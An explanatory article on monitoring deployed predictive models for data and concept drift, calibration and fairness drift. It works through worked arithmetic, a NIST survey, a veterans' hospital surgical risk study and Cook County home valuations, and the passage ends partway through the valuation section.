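# Monitoring Deployed Models for Changes in Fairness, Legal Compliance and Public Trust as well as Accuracy

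## What is measured after a model is put to use

In machine learning, monitoring means measuring a model repeatedly after an organisation has begun to use it. A predictive model is a rule, learned from past records, that turns inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure into a prediction, usually a probability. Before release, its developers test the rule on records they kept out of training. A good result reflects the people, prices and laws of the period those records come from. After release, patients age, prices change and legislatures pass new laws, but the rule stays the same until somebody changes it.

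An organisation may want to know about a model's accuracy (whether its predictions match what later happens), fairness (whether it serves some groups of people worse than others), compliance (whether it meets the requirements of a law, a settlement or a policy) and public trust (whether people believe in it). Trust is distinct from reliance, which is how far people act on the model. Each of the four needs its own data. A hospital can compute accuracy from patient records, but to measure fairness it must also know which group each patient belongs to, and it learns about trust mainly by asking people.

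In practice, accuracy gets most of the attention. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners who build or need monitoring tools. All 13 counted performance and changes in the data as part of monitoring, and five stressed fairness, bias and model versions. The sample is small and some years old, but the order of priorities is easy to explain because the tools grew out of research on changing data.

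### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change over time in P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs X, or in the mix of people or items that the model handles. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the true outcome Y for a given input. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), analysts detect changes in P(X) by comparing samples of inputs, and changes in P(Y | X) by comparing prediction errors. Measuring these errors requires outcome labels, the recorded true results, which may arrive months or years late.

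*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop's model that predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off because page visits from younger users have dropped. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless data drift. Or a competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger customers behave, so that a browsing pattern that used to mark a loyal customer now marks one about to leave. This is concept drift, and the shop should retrain the model. It is also possible that an engineer changed the format of a log file and the numbers are wrong. The alarm looks the same in every case, so the engineer on call has to consult marketing calendars and error logs to identify the cause.

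Concept drift can also occur without triggering an alarm. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, took a public set of about 590,000 transactions used in fraud detection, injected several kinds of drift, and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. Monitors that worked without outcomes caught every case in which the inputs had shifted, but missed concept drift whenever the distribution of inputs stayed the same. This was unavoidable, because a test on the inputs alone cannot detect a change that leaves their distribution intact. Such drift is a realistic worry, because fraudsters try to make stolen-card purchases look like everyone else's.

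### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right:

accuracy = P(Ŷ = Y) = (true positives + true negatives) / all cases

Most models produce a probability, so someone must choose a threshold above which the prediction counts as "yes" before accuracy can be measured. Accuracy depends on that threshold, and it can be high even when the model is useless. If 2% of patients develop a disease, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 98% accurate.

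The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the threshold. Pick at random one person who had the event and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher score to the person who had it:

AUC = P(score of a random case with the event > score of a random case without it)

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect ranking.

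Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. For every predicted risk r, a calibrated model satisfies

P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = r) = r

Of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the event.

A model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 on data from 894 women. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would not detect the error. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that surgeons often use to decide on more extensive surgery.

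### Group fairness and why its measures conflict

Group fairness measures apply the same kind of arithmetic to each group separately and compare the results. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a chosen measure. A denotes the group a person belongs to, and a and b denote two such groups.

Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) holds when the model selects the same share of each group:

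P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds holds when the model makes errors at the same rates in each group. Among people whose true outcome is positive, it selects the same share in both groups (the true positive rate), and among people whose true outcome is negative it also selects the same share in both (the false positive rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

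Demographic parity needs no outcome labels. Equalized odds does, which makes it much harder to monitor where outcomes come late.

These measures conflict when the groups differ in their base rates, the shares for whom the outcome is positive. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use the example of an invented bank with 8,000 mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repaid on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In the first scenario, the bank's classifier selects 30% of each group, and within each group it selects 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad ones. This satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the classifier is no better at identifying good payers than random selection.

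Suppose the bank replaces it with a useful one, which selects 80% of good payers and 20% of bad payers in both groups. Equalized odds still holds. The selection rate of a group is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

which gives 40% for experienced workers and 26% for young ones. Demographic parity has gone. To restore it the bank would have to accept more young applicants who will not repay or refuse more experienced ones who will, and then the error rates would differ. Being selected also means different things in the two groups: about 67% of the selected experienced workers repay, against 31% of the selected young ones.

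*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises proofs that, when base rates differ between groups, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible, except in degenerate cases such as a lottery. The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. Bargh and colleagues recount that its designers had aimed for a risk flag that meant the same for every group, while critics showed that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high-risk. Both sides could be right, so somebody has to choose which measure to use, and the choice depends on the decision at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads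 against one threshold.

The choice of measure also affects what monitoring will find. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups, but the features of people with the same group and outcome keep the same distribution. They prove that equalized odds still holds after such a change and that demographic parity generally does not. A useful classifier can satisfy parity both before and after only if the changes in the two groups offset each other. In the bank's case, if young workers' repayment rate rose from 10% to 25%, their selection rate would rise from 26% to 35%. The gap in selection would shrink from 14 points to 5, and the gaps in error rates would stay at zero. The theorem does not apply if the features of people who repay change.

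### A gap that overall accuracy hides

Take a model that handles two groups. Group A supplies 80% of the cases and group B 20%. At launch the model is 90% accurate in both. A year later it is 92% accurate in group A and 82% accurate in group B. Overall accuracy is

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 82% = 73.6% + 16.4% = 90%

exactly what it was at launch, and a ten-point gap has opened.

In 10,000 cases, the model made 1,000 errors at launch, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. It now makes 640 in group A and 360 in group B, so the total is unchanged. Because group A is four times the size of group B, each percentage point of accuracy gained in A can offset a loss of four points in B. An overall average can therefore hide larger losses in smaller groups.

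Such a change in a fairness gap after deployment, in either direction, is called fairness drift, a term that *Fairness Drift* (2026) traces to a 2025 study of clinical models. Accuracy can be computed separately for each group, but small samples make the results hard to interpret. With 2,000 cases from group B, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 82% is far more than chance would explain, whereas with 50 it could easily be luck. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors who compare a single estimate with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and overlook real disparities in large ones.

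### Changed data and missed goals

Whether a ten-point gap is a fault depends on the system's declared goals. A declared goal is a standard that a developer, operator, court or legislature has stated in advance for the system, such as a maximum gap between groups. A departure is a measured failure to meet a declared goal, whether or not the data have changed. Leest and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, which checks whether the assumptions made during development still hold, from validation, which checks whether the model achieves what its owners intended.

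The answer to one of these two questions does not determine the answer to the other. The table below applies the four-fifths rule to the bank example. This guideline from US employment practice says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the group selected most often.

| | Declared goal met | Declared goal missed |
|---|---|---|
| Data have not changed | The bank has promised equalized odds. This year's applicants resemble last year's, and error rates still match across the groups. | Same bank, same applicants, same error rates. A regulator extends the four-fifths rule to mortgages. The bank selects 26% of one group and 40% of the other, a ratio of 0.65, and is in breach from the day the rule takes effect. |
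| Data have changed | COVID-19 patients begin to appear among a hospital's chest X-rays. The model's AUC stays where it was. | The four-fifths rule is already in force and the bank meets it, at 35% to 40%. A downturn cuts young workers' repayment rate from 25% to 10%, the bank now selects 26% of them, and the ratio falls to 0.65. |

The X-ray case is real and comes from *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. The drift test detected the first wave with some delay, but the AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions the model is meant to detect, hardly changed. This fits the "goal met" cell only if the goal was a steady average AUC. In the study's simulated shifts, the scores for single conditions changed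 more than the averages did. A firmer example is a hospital tool that guides the use of blood cultures. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports a year of checks on it against statistical control limits, from October 2021 to September 2022. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, but neither the AUC (0.78 on average) nor the other performance scores crossed a limit.

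Drift monitoring cannot detect a breach caused only by a new rule. Neither the applicants nor the model has changed, so comparing this month with last month shows no drift. Drift monitoring also misses a model that has failed its goal since the first day, because its performance is consistently bad.

A drift test compares a reference sample from the past with a recent sample. The analyst computes a distance between the two and estimates how often randomly reshuffling the pooled records would produce a distance at least as large. If that would happen only rarely, the test raises an alarm. The result depends only on the data and the cut-off for "rarely". In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representation of X-ray images inside two classifiers, but only in directions that the final layer does not use, so the outputs stayed the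 same to within rounding error. A monitor on the internal representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. The intervention is artificial, but it shows that a statistically sound alarm can go off when no prediction has changed.

Whether a drift alarm goes off also depends partly on how much data the hospital collects. When Kore and colleagues simulated a growing share of male patients, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result, but samples of 4,000 did at a 40% increase.

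A test for departure has a different shape. It needs a measure m, a definition of the groups, a period, and a limit c, and it checks whether

|m(group A) − m(group B)| ≤ c

The two values of m come from the records, but people must choose c and decide whether m should be accuracy, selection rate or false positive rate. Many teams require the model to be no worse than it was at launch. This is a reasonable default, but using it means deciding that the model was good enough at launch. The bank's 14-point gap in selection could hold steady for ten years, meeting this standard every month while breaking the four-fifths rule throughout.

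### NIST's survey of the field

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied what people in the field monitor and what hinders them. It held three workshops in April and May, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for NIST's AI Consortium. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and staff did the same with passages from the papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They report a total attendance of more than 250, although their three head counts add up to 216.

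They arrive at six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it measures | Drift, fairness, compliance and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Drift and loss of performance |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service | None |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Users' perceptions and trust |
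| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | None |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, regulations, standards and guidelines | Legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Whether some groups suffer more harm than others |

Compliance and operational monitoring accounted for smaller shares of both the workshop remarks and the literature than the other categories did. These shares reflect what people talked and wrote about, in a sample that leans towards generative AI and ends in June 2025. They do not measure how much compliance work companies do, some of which lawyers may handle without publishing anything.

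Rao and colleagues found that, for functionality, practitioners seemed less troubled by what to track than by how to track it. For compliance, the difficulty lay mostly in knowing what to monitor. Participants complained that policy was complex and changing, which corresponds to the new-rule cell of the table above. Some also asked for agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Better statistical tools would help with functionality, but would do much less for a team that does not know which number the law requires it to meet.

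Rao and colleagues give neither fairness nor trust its own category. Group disparity comes up under large-scale impacts, where a participant asked how to check that certain groups are not disproportionately experiencing an adverse event. Trust appears under human factors, in a remark that researchers still need to disentangle how users perceive chatbots and how far they trust them. Leest and colleagues divide the field differently, putting fairness under performance monitoring, next to accuracy. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and this has practical consequences for fairness. A ten-point accuracy gap between two groups could be a functionality problem, a compliance problem if a statute sets a limit, or a large-scale impact if many people are affected. An organisation that gave each category to a different team might find that no team was measuring the gap, even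 though it fell within the remit of all of them.

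## Surgical risk models in US veterans' hospitals, 2013 to 2023

Hospitals that maintain their prediction models usually check performance on all patients together and correct the model when performance drops. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) examined how this routine affects performance gaps between patient groups. They built three surgical risk models on 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and applied them to operations from 2014 to 2023, once unchanged and once with corrections during that period. Comparing the two versions separates changes over time from changes due to maintenance.

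The term fairness drift goes back to an earlier research agenda from the same group at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, defined it as "differential performance drift across subpopulations". They asked, but did not answer, when such a change should lead a hospital to pause a tool. By 2025 the group had added the updating process as a second possible cause of fairness drift.

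The agenda also includes a good example of how much a performance figure depends on who the patients are. Vanderbilt runs a model that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, clinicians had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader set of patients, and the median rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient the median was 22, so the model still worked about as well for them, though the overall figure did not show this.

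### Three models and 1.7 million operations

The VA study covers 1,739,666 surgical cases. Davis and colleagues used 70% of the 172,345 cases from 2013 for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The other 1,567,321 cases date from January 2014 to September 2023. Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs follow a public risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and include the procedure, chronic illnesses and vital signs. The models do not use race, but the researchers needed race records to monitor them.

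| Event within 30 days of surgery | Rate in 2013 | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Recalibrations, 2014 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1% | 0.877 | 3.8% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 2 |
| Unplanned readmission | 9.3% | 0.760 | 8.8% | 69.4% | 68.0% | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 0.851 | 3.7% | 72.2% | 80.8% | 4 |

Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate, and specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model leaves unflagged. Accuracy combines them:

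accuracy = event rate × sensitivity + (1 − event rate) × specificity

Deaths are so rare that correctly predicted deaths account for less than one percentage point of the death model's 77.6% accuracy. A fall in accuracy in this study therefore mostly means more false alarms.

At the start, the death model was 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, the readmission model 9.6 points and the pneumonia model 9.0 points. Women had fewer complications, so the models probably flagged fewer of them and raised fewer false alarms. But the models also missed a larger share of the women who did have complications, with sensitivity 13.8 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model. Davis and colleagues note that some gaps of this kind follow by definition when groups with different event rates share one threshold. They focused mainly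 on how the gaps changed.

### The maintenance procedure

The updated versions went through a three-part procedure that Davis developed in a 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*.

The first part is a dynamic calibration curve. An ordinary calibration curve shows, for each predicted risk, how often the event happened in a fixed batch of patients. A dynamic curve changes as outcomes arrive. In its simplest logistic form it is

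log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds predicted by the model)

where a = 0 and b = 1 mean perfect calibration. When a patient's outcome becomes known, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent moves a and b a small step in the direction that would have improved the curve's estimate for that patient. A standard rule called Adam sets the size of the steps, and so how quickly the curve adapts. The distance between the model's prediction and the curve is the calibration error. If the model predicts 10% and the curve is at 8%, the error is two points.

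The second part decides when the errors have grown enough to act on. It uses ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed for data that arrive in a stream. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors in time order, tries different points at which to cut it into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages. The VA version raises an alarm if, for some cut,

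average error in the newer part − average error in the older part > ε

The margin ε shrinks as the two parts of the window gain patients, so ADWIN needs more patients to confirm a small change. It drops the older part after an alarm and otherwise lets the window grow, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether to compare months or years. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. Davis and colleagues made the test one-sided, so that it ignores improvements, and used the data in the recent window to update the model.

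The third part chooses the update. There were four options:

- keep the current model
- correct the intercept, which adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds
- recalibrate linearly, which also stretches or compresses the spread of the risks
- recalibrate flexibly, which allows the correction to bend

According to *Learning from drops*, a review of blood-based cancer tests, an intercept correction adjusts for a change in baseline risk, and conservative updates like this one can be enough when a model still ranks patients well. The VA procedure compares the update options and selects the simplest one that performs about as well as the more complex ones.

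Suppose readmissions have become rarer and the chosen correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.77. A predicted risk of 40% drops to 34%, and a risk of 10% drops to 7.9%, below the readmission model's 8.8% threshold. The model now flags only patients whose original score was above about 11.1%.

None of the updating options retrains the trees. A correction that keeps the patients in the same order leaves each group's AUC unchanged. With a fixed threshold, it affects accuracy only by moving the equivalent cut-off on the original predictions, by the same amount for women and men. This probably explains much of Davis and colleagues' finding that updating affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps between groups.

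Sex and race also play no part in the trigger, which depends only on calibration in the whole population. About 91% of the patients were men. Imagine a group of patients with a predicted risk of 10%, in which the true risk is 10.3% for the men and 7% for the women. The overall rate is

0.91 × 10.3% + 0.09 × 7% = 10.0%

and the calibration curve looks perfect, although the model overstates the women's risk by three points.

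### Where the gaps moved

Without updates, accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three models, most of all in the readmission model. Updating stabilised the calibration of the death and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, whereas it restored both in the readmission model. However, the readmission model's sensitivity, which had been rising without updates, fell below its 2013 level after them. The readmission rate had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3% over the period, so the updates most likely lowered the predicted risks, which reduces false alarms but misses more true cases.

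The gaps followed no single pattern.

| Gap | Model | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black and white patients | Readmission | Stable | Stable |
| | Pneumonia | Widened | Accuracy improved in both groups, but the gap remained |
| Calibration, Black and white patients | All three | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |
| Accuracy, women and men | Readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
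| | Death | Widened | Widened more slowly |
| | Pneumonia | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Calibration, women and men | Pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than without updates in later years |

The readmission model drifted more than the others overall, but in much the same way for Black and white patients, and the gap between them held steady. A hospital could therefore have seen a serious loss of performance with no fairness drift by race. The model's accuracy gap between women and men did widen, but the updates largely reversed this, even though no one had designed them to.

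The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Accuracy had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients and the gap later grew, which implies that it ended up lower for them than for white patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained.

Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating partly limited the growth of the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes. But their test for such an effect found no significant effect (P = 0.73 to 0.75), so the table uses the test result.

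### A gap that narrowed because men's predictions got worse

The pneumonia model shows most clearly that a gap between groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, the average distance between predicted risks and observed rates, where zero is perfect. In 2013 the index was 0.004 higher for women than for men (uncertainty interval 0 to 0.008), so the model was if anything slightly better calibrated for men. Over the next ten years calibration hardly changed for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the gap and made the model fairer as measured by parity.

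Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index stays at 0.010 for women and rises from 0.006 to 0.009 for men. The gap shrinks from 0.004 to 0.001 without any improvement for women, because predictions for a great many men have become worse.

Updating the model then reversed this. It improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, and in later years the gap was larger than in the model that was never updated. Davis and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of men in the data (1,580,989 cases, against 158,677 for women), since a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects the men. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have preferred the model without updates, although the updated one was better calibrated for both sexes.

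Meanwhile, the accuracy gap between men and women grew in the unchanged model as the calibration gap shrank, so judgments of its fairness depend on the measure used, as in the COMPAS dispute. Worsening predictions for men can produce both trends. Men started with slightly better calibration than women but with accuracy nine points lower, so a decline in both would narrow the first gap and widen the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the updates repaired the men's calibration without closing the accuracy gap.

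One solution is to set targets beyond equality between groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a scoping review, recommends a minimum acceptable performance for every group. It notes that a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from one between 0.70 and 0.60. A minimum for each group's calibration could have caught the decline among men, which looked like progress when only the gap between groups was measured. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* warns that fairness corrections often make a model worse for the groups it served well. It proposes measuring the clinical value each group gets from the model, counting the people it helps and those it harms or misses.

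### Can an audit tell whether an update narrowed a gap?

Davis and colleagues judged the effect of updating partly by looking at the trends. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how reliable a formal comparison would be. They had the updated model and the unchanged one score the same fresh records in every period, and defined the effect of updating as

D = average over periods of ( |gap of updated model| − |gap of unchanged model| )

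A negative D means that updating reduced the gap. Estimates of D can be biased because it is calculated from absolute values. Even if two groups have the same true positive rate, a sample will show a small difference between them, and taking the absolute value makes that difference a positive gap whichever group has the higher rate. In one of their examples, the unchanged model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five points. With 500 relevant cases per period in one group and 2,000 in the other, the unchanged model appears on average to have a gap of about two points, so the estimated increase is about three points instead of five. Averaging over more periods does not help, because each period has the same bias.

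Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 records per period, to test whether the gap in true positive rates had changed by more than half a point. A common method of computing the uncertainty interval gave a correct verdict in 78 audits and a wrong one in three, and left 1,919 undecided. An alternative method gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones on the same data. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were findings of a reduction that had not happened. A hospital that wanted to show its update worked could therefore get many more definite answers by changing the formula, but it would also get more false reassurance.

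They also found the narrowing problem in real data. In a US Census example about employment, regular updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the analysts weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead.

### How far the VA findings reach

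Although the VA study is large, the groups within it are often small. Women account for roughly 3,700 operations per quarter, and fewer than 90 of those would have led to pneumonia, so an estimate of sensitivity from these cases is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Native American patients had 11,396 operations over the whole evaluation period, or about 290 operations and perhaps three deaths per quarter. Davis and colleagues therefore compared only Black and white patients, and could not say how the models performed for patients of other races.

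The researchers also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, which produces some false findings by chance, though they used a stricter cut-off than usual (P < 0.01). Because the tests were for straight-line trends, they could easily miss a gap that opened during the pandemic and closed two years later.

Davis and colleagues used old records to reconstruct what the models would have predicted, so the predictions never guided anyone's care. In a working hospital, a surgeon may act on a high predicted risk and prevent the pneumonia, which makes the prediction look wrong. Davis and colleagues had listed this feedback in 2022 among the unsolved problems of updating models. Reconstructing the predictions keeps the feedback out of the comparison, but it also means the study can't show whether a wider gap led to worse treatment.

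Two other studies come closer to practice. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a score that the VA uses to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans. They recalculated the score for past years and looked at the patients above the 90th percentile. Between the first and last years of the study, the share of these patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false positives rose by an estimated 18,288. Some of this change was inevitable because the score flags roughly the top tenth of patients whatever the overall level of risk, and the share of all veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

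*Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* summarises a 2025 study by Colacci and colleagues of a hospital tool that warns of patient deterioration. The researchers compared predictions, subsequent care and outcomes across patient groups. Sensitivity was similar across groups, and they detected no differences in deaths or transfers to intensive care. Documentation of patients' goals for their care improved notably for one underserved group, which a metric computed from predictions alone would have missed.

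### Fairness as a trigger for updating

Davis and colleagues conclude that hospitals should state their fairness expectations for each model and that researchers should develop drift detectors and model updates that take subgroups into account. Their study had no declared goal for the size of a fairness gap, so they could find fairness drift but not departures from a goal.

A fairness alarm would need a different remedy as well as a different trigger. In the example of patients with a predicted risk of 10%, no correction applied to both sexes can fix the women's predictions without making the men's worse. The hospital would have to recalibrate women and men separately or retrain the model with inputs that account for the difference. Recalibrating separately by race would make the predictions depend on race, which Davis and colleagues had left out of their models.

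Recent work has made more progress in monitoring gaps in error rates between groups of patients than in acting on them. *KAISEN* (2026) applies a sequential alarm to these gaps. Its developers say that little other work does this for clinical AI, and they describe theirs as an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that does attach consequences to breaching a fairness limit, though it schedules nurses and predicts nothing about patients. The hospital audits the distribution of undesirable shifts every quarter, partly against the four-fifths rule. A breach triggers an alert, which a committee of managers, technical staff, an ethicist, a legal adviser and an elected nurse reviews at its monthly meeting. A drop of more than 0.03 in R², a measure of how well the model fits the data, separately triggers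 retraining.

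## Home valuations in Cook County, 2017 to 2023

Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, uses a model to value homes for property tax. Each valuation normally stays in force for three years, whereas the models in the veterans' hospitals made a new prediction for every new patient. House prices move during those three years, so a fairness gap can open or close even though neither the model nor its output has changed. In *Fairness Drift*, Meng Liu of Washington University in St. Louis measures these changes by comparing the valuations with sale prices. Liu also tries to separate them from the effect of a new valuation model, which the county introduced in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

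### How an assessment sets a tax bill

The county assessor estimates what each home was worth on 1 January of the assessment year. Schools and other local bodies decide how much money to raise, and the assessments divide that sum among property owners. For a home, the calculation is

tax bill = (10% × estimated market value × state equalizer − exemptions) × tax rate

where the equalizer is a multiplier that applies to every assessed value. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Your Assessment Notice and Tax Bill* gives the example of a home valued at $100,000. Ten per cent of that is $10,000, and the 2019 equalizer of 2.916 turns it into $29,160. The homeowner exemption takes off $10,000, and a tax rate of 8% on the remaining $19,160 gives a bill of $1,532.80.

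Because the total is fixed, an error in one owner's assessment changes what the others pay. But if the assessor valued every property 14% too low, the tax rate would rise to compensate and everyone would pay the same, apart from the effect of exemptions. In Liu's main sample of 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, the county's home values were on average roughly 14% below sale prices. A county can therefore become fairer while its values remain inaccurate, and The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) describes Cook County this way.

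### The price slope

The assessment-to-price ratio is the assessor's estimate of a home's market value divided by its sale price. A ratio of 1 is exactly right. The price slope β describes how the ratio changes from cheap homes to expensive ones:

ln(ratio) = a + β × ln(sale price)

A slope of zero means the county values all homes at the same fraction of their price. If the slope is negative, the county values cheaper homes at a higher fraction of their price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes pay more than their share of property tax.

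In 2020 Chicago's slope was about −0.43. A home that sold for $543,000 had a price 2.72 times that of a $200,000 home, or one unit higher on the logarithmic scale, so its ratio was e^(−0.43) = 0.65 times the cheaper home's. If the county valued the cheaper home at its full price, it valued the expensive one at only 65% of its price.

Sale prices depend partly on luck, which can make the slope negative even when valuations are correct, so zero is not quite the right target. Suppose an assessor correctly values two identical homes at $200,000 each. One owner sells in a hurry for $180,000, and the other finds an eager buyer at $220,000. The ratios are 1.11 and 0.91, and the line through these two points has a slope of −1. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

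### Fixed values and moving prices

Suppose two homes together owe $8,000 in tax, with no exemptions. The assessor values the cheaper home too high and the more expensive one too low, and keeps both values for three years.

| | Start | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper home: assessor's value | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Cheaper home: market price | $100,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
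| Cheaper home: ratio | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Expensive home: assessor's value | $360,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Expensive home: market price | $400,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Expensive home: ratio | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Price slope | −0.21 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Cheaper home's tax | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Its tax if shared in proportion to price | $1,600 | $2,000 | $2,286 |

The owner of the cheaper home pays $2,000 every year. At first this is $400 too much, after two years it is right, and after three it is $286 too little. The cause is concept drift, since the same house now has a different price. If the expensive home had gained value faster, the original gap would have widened instead.

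### Cook County's new model

Until 2018 the county fitted a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then adjusted values by hand without documenting the changes. A regression that applies the same coefficients to every home in a township pulls estimates towards the middle, so they are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. Berry (2019) notes in *Reassessing the Property Tax* that analysts had documented the problem since the 1970s. It became a political issue only after a *Chicago Tribune* series, and the assessor, Joseph Berrios, lost his seat.

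His successor, Fritz Kaegi, took office in December 2018 and adopted uniformity standards in line with those of the International Association of Assessing Officers, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Civic Consulting Alliance releases study on 2018 Residential Assessments in Chicago*. From 2021 the county estimated home values with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The new model also used more detailed location data, such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport.

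*Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2025) summarises a University of Chicago evaluation that compares Kaegi's assessments with his predecessor's. The $1.9 billion is the tax that owners of low- and middle-priced homes no longer pay. Liu points out that the evaluation does not estimate what would have happened without the reform, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the market.

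### Separating the model from the market

The county reassesses one of its three areas each year. When Chicago received its new values in 2021, the suburbs still had old ones. Liu used this for a difference-in-differences estimate, here applied to slopes:

effect of the new values = change in Chicago's slope − change in the suburbs' slope over the same quarters

The slopes compare homes sold in the same township in the same quarter, so a general rise in prices or assessments there does not affect them. The suburbs' assessed values were frozen, so their slope could change only if prices changed or a different mix of homes came up for sale. Subtracting that change from Chicago's removes market effects common to both.

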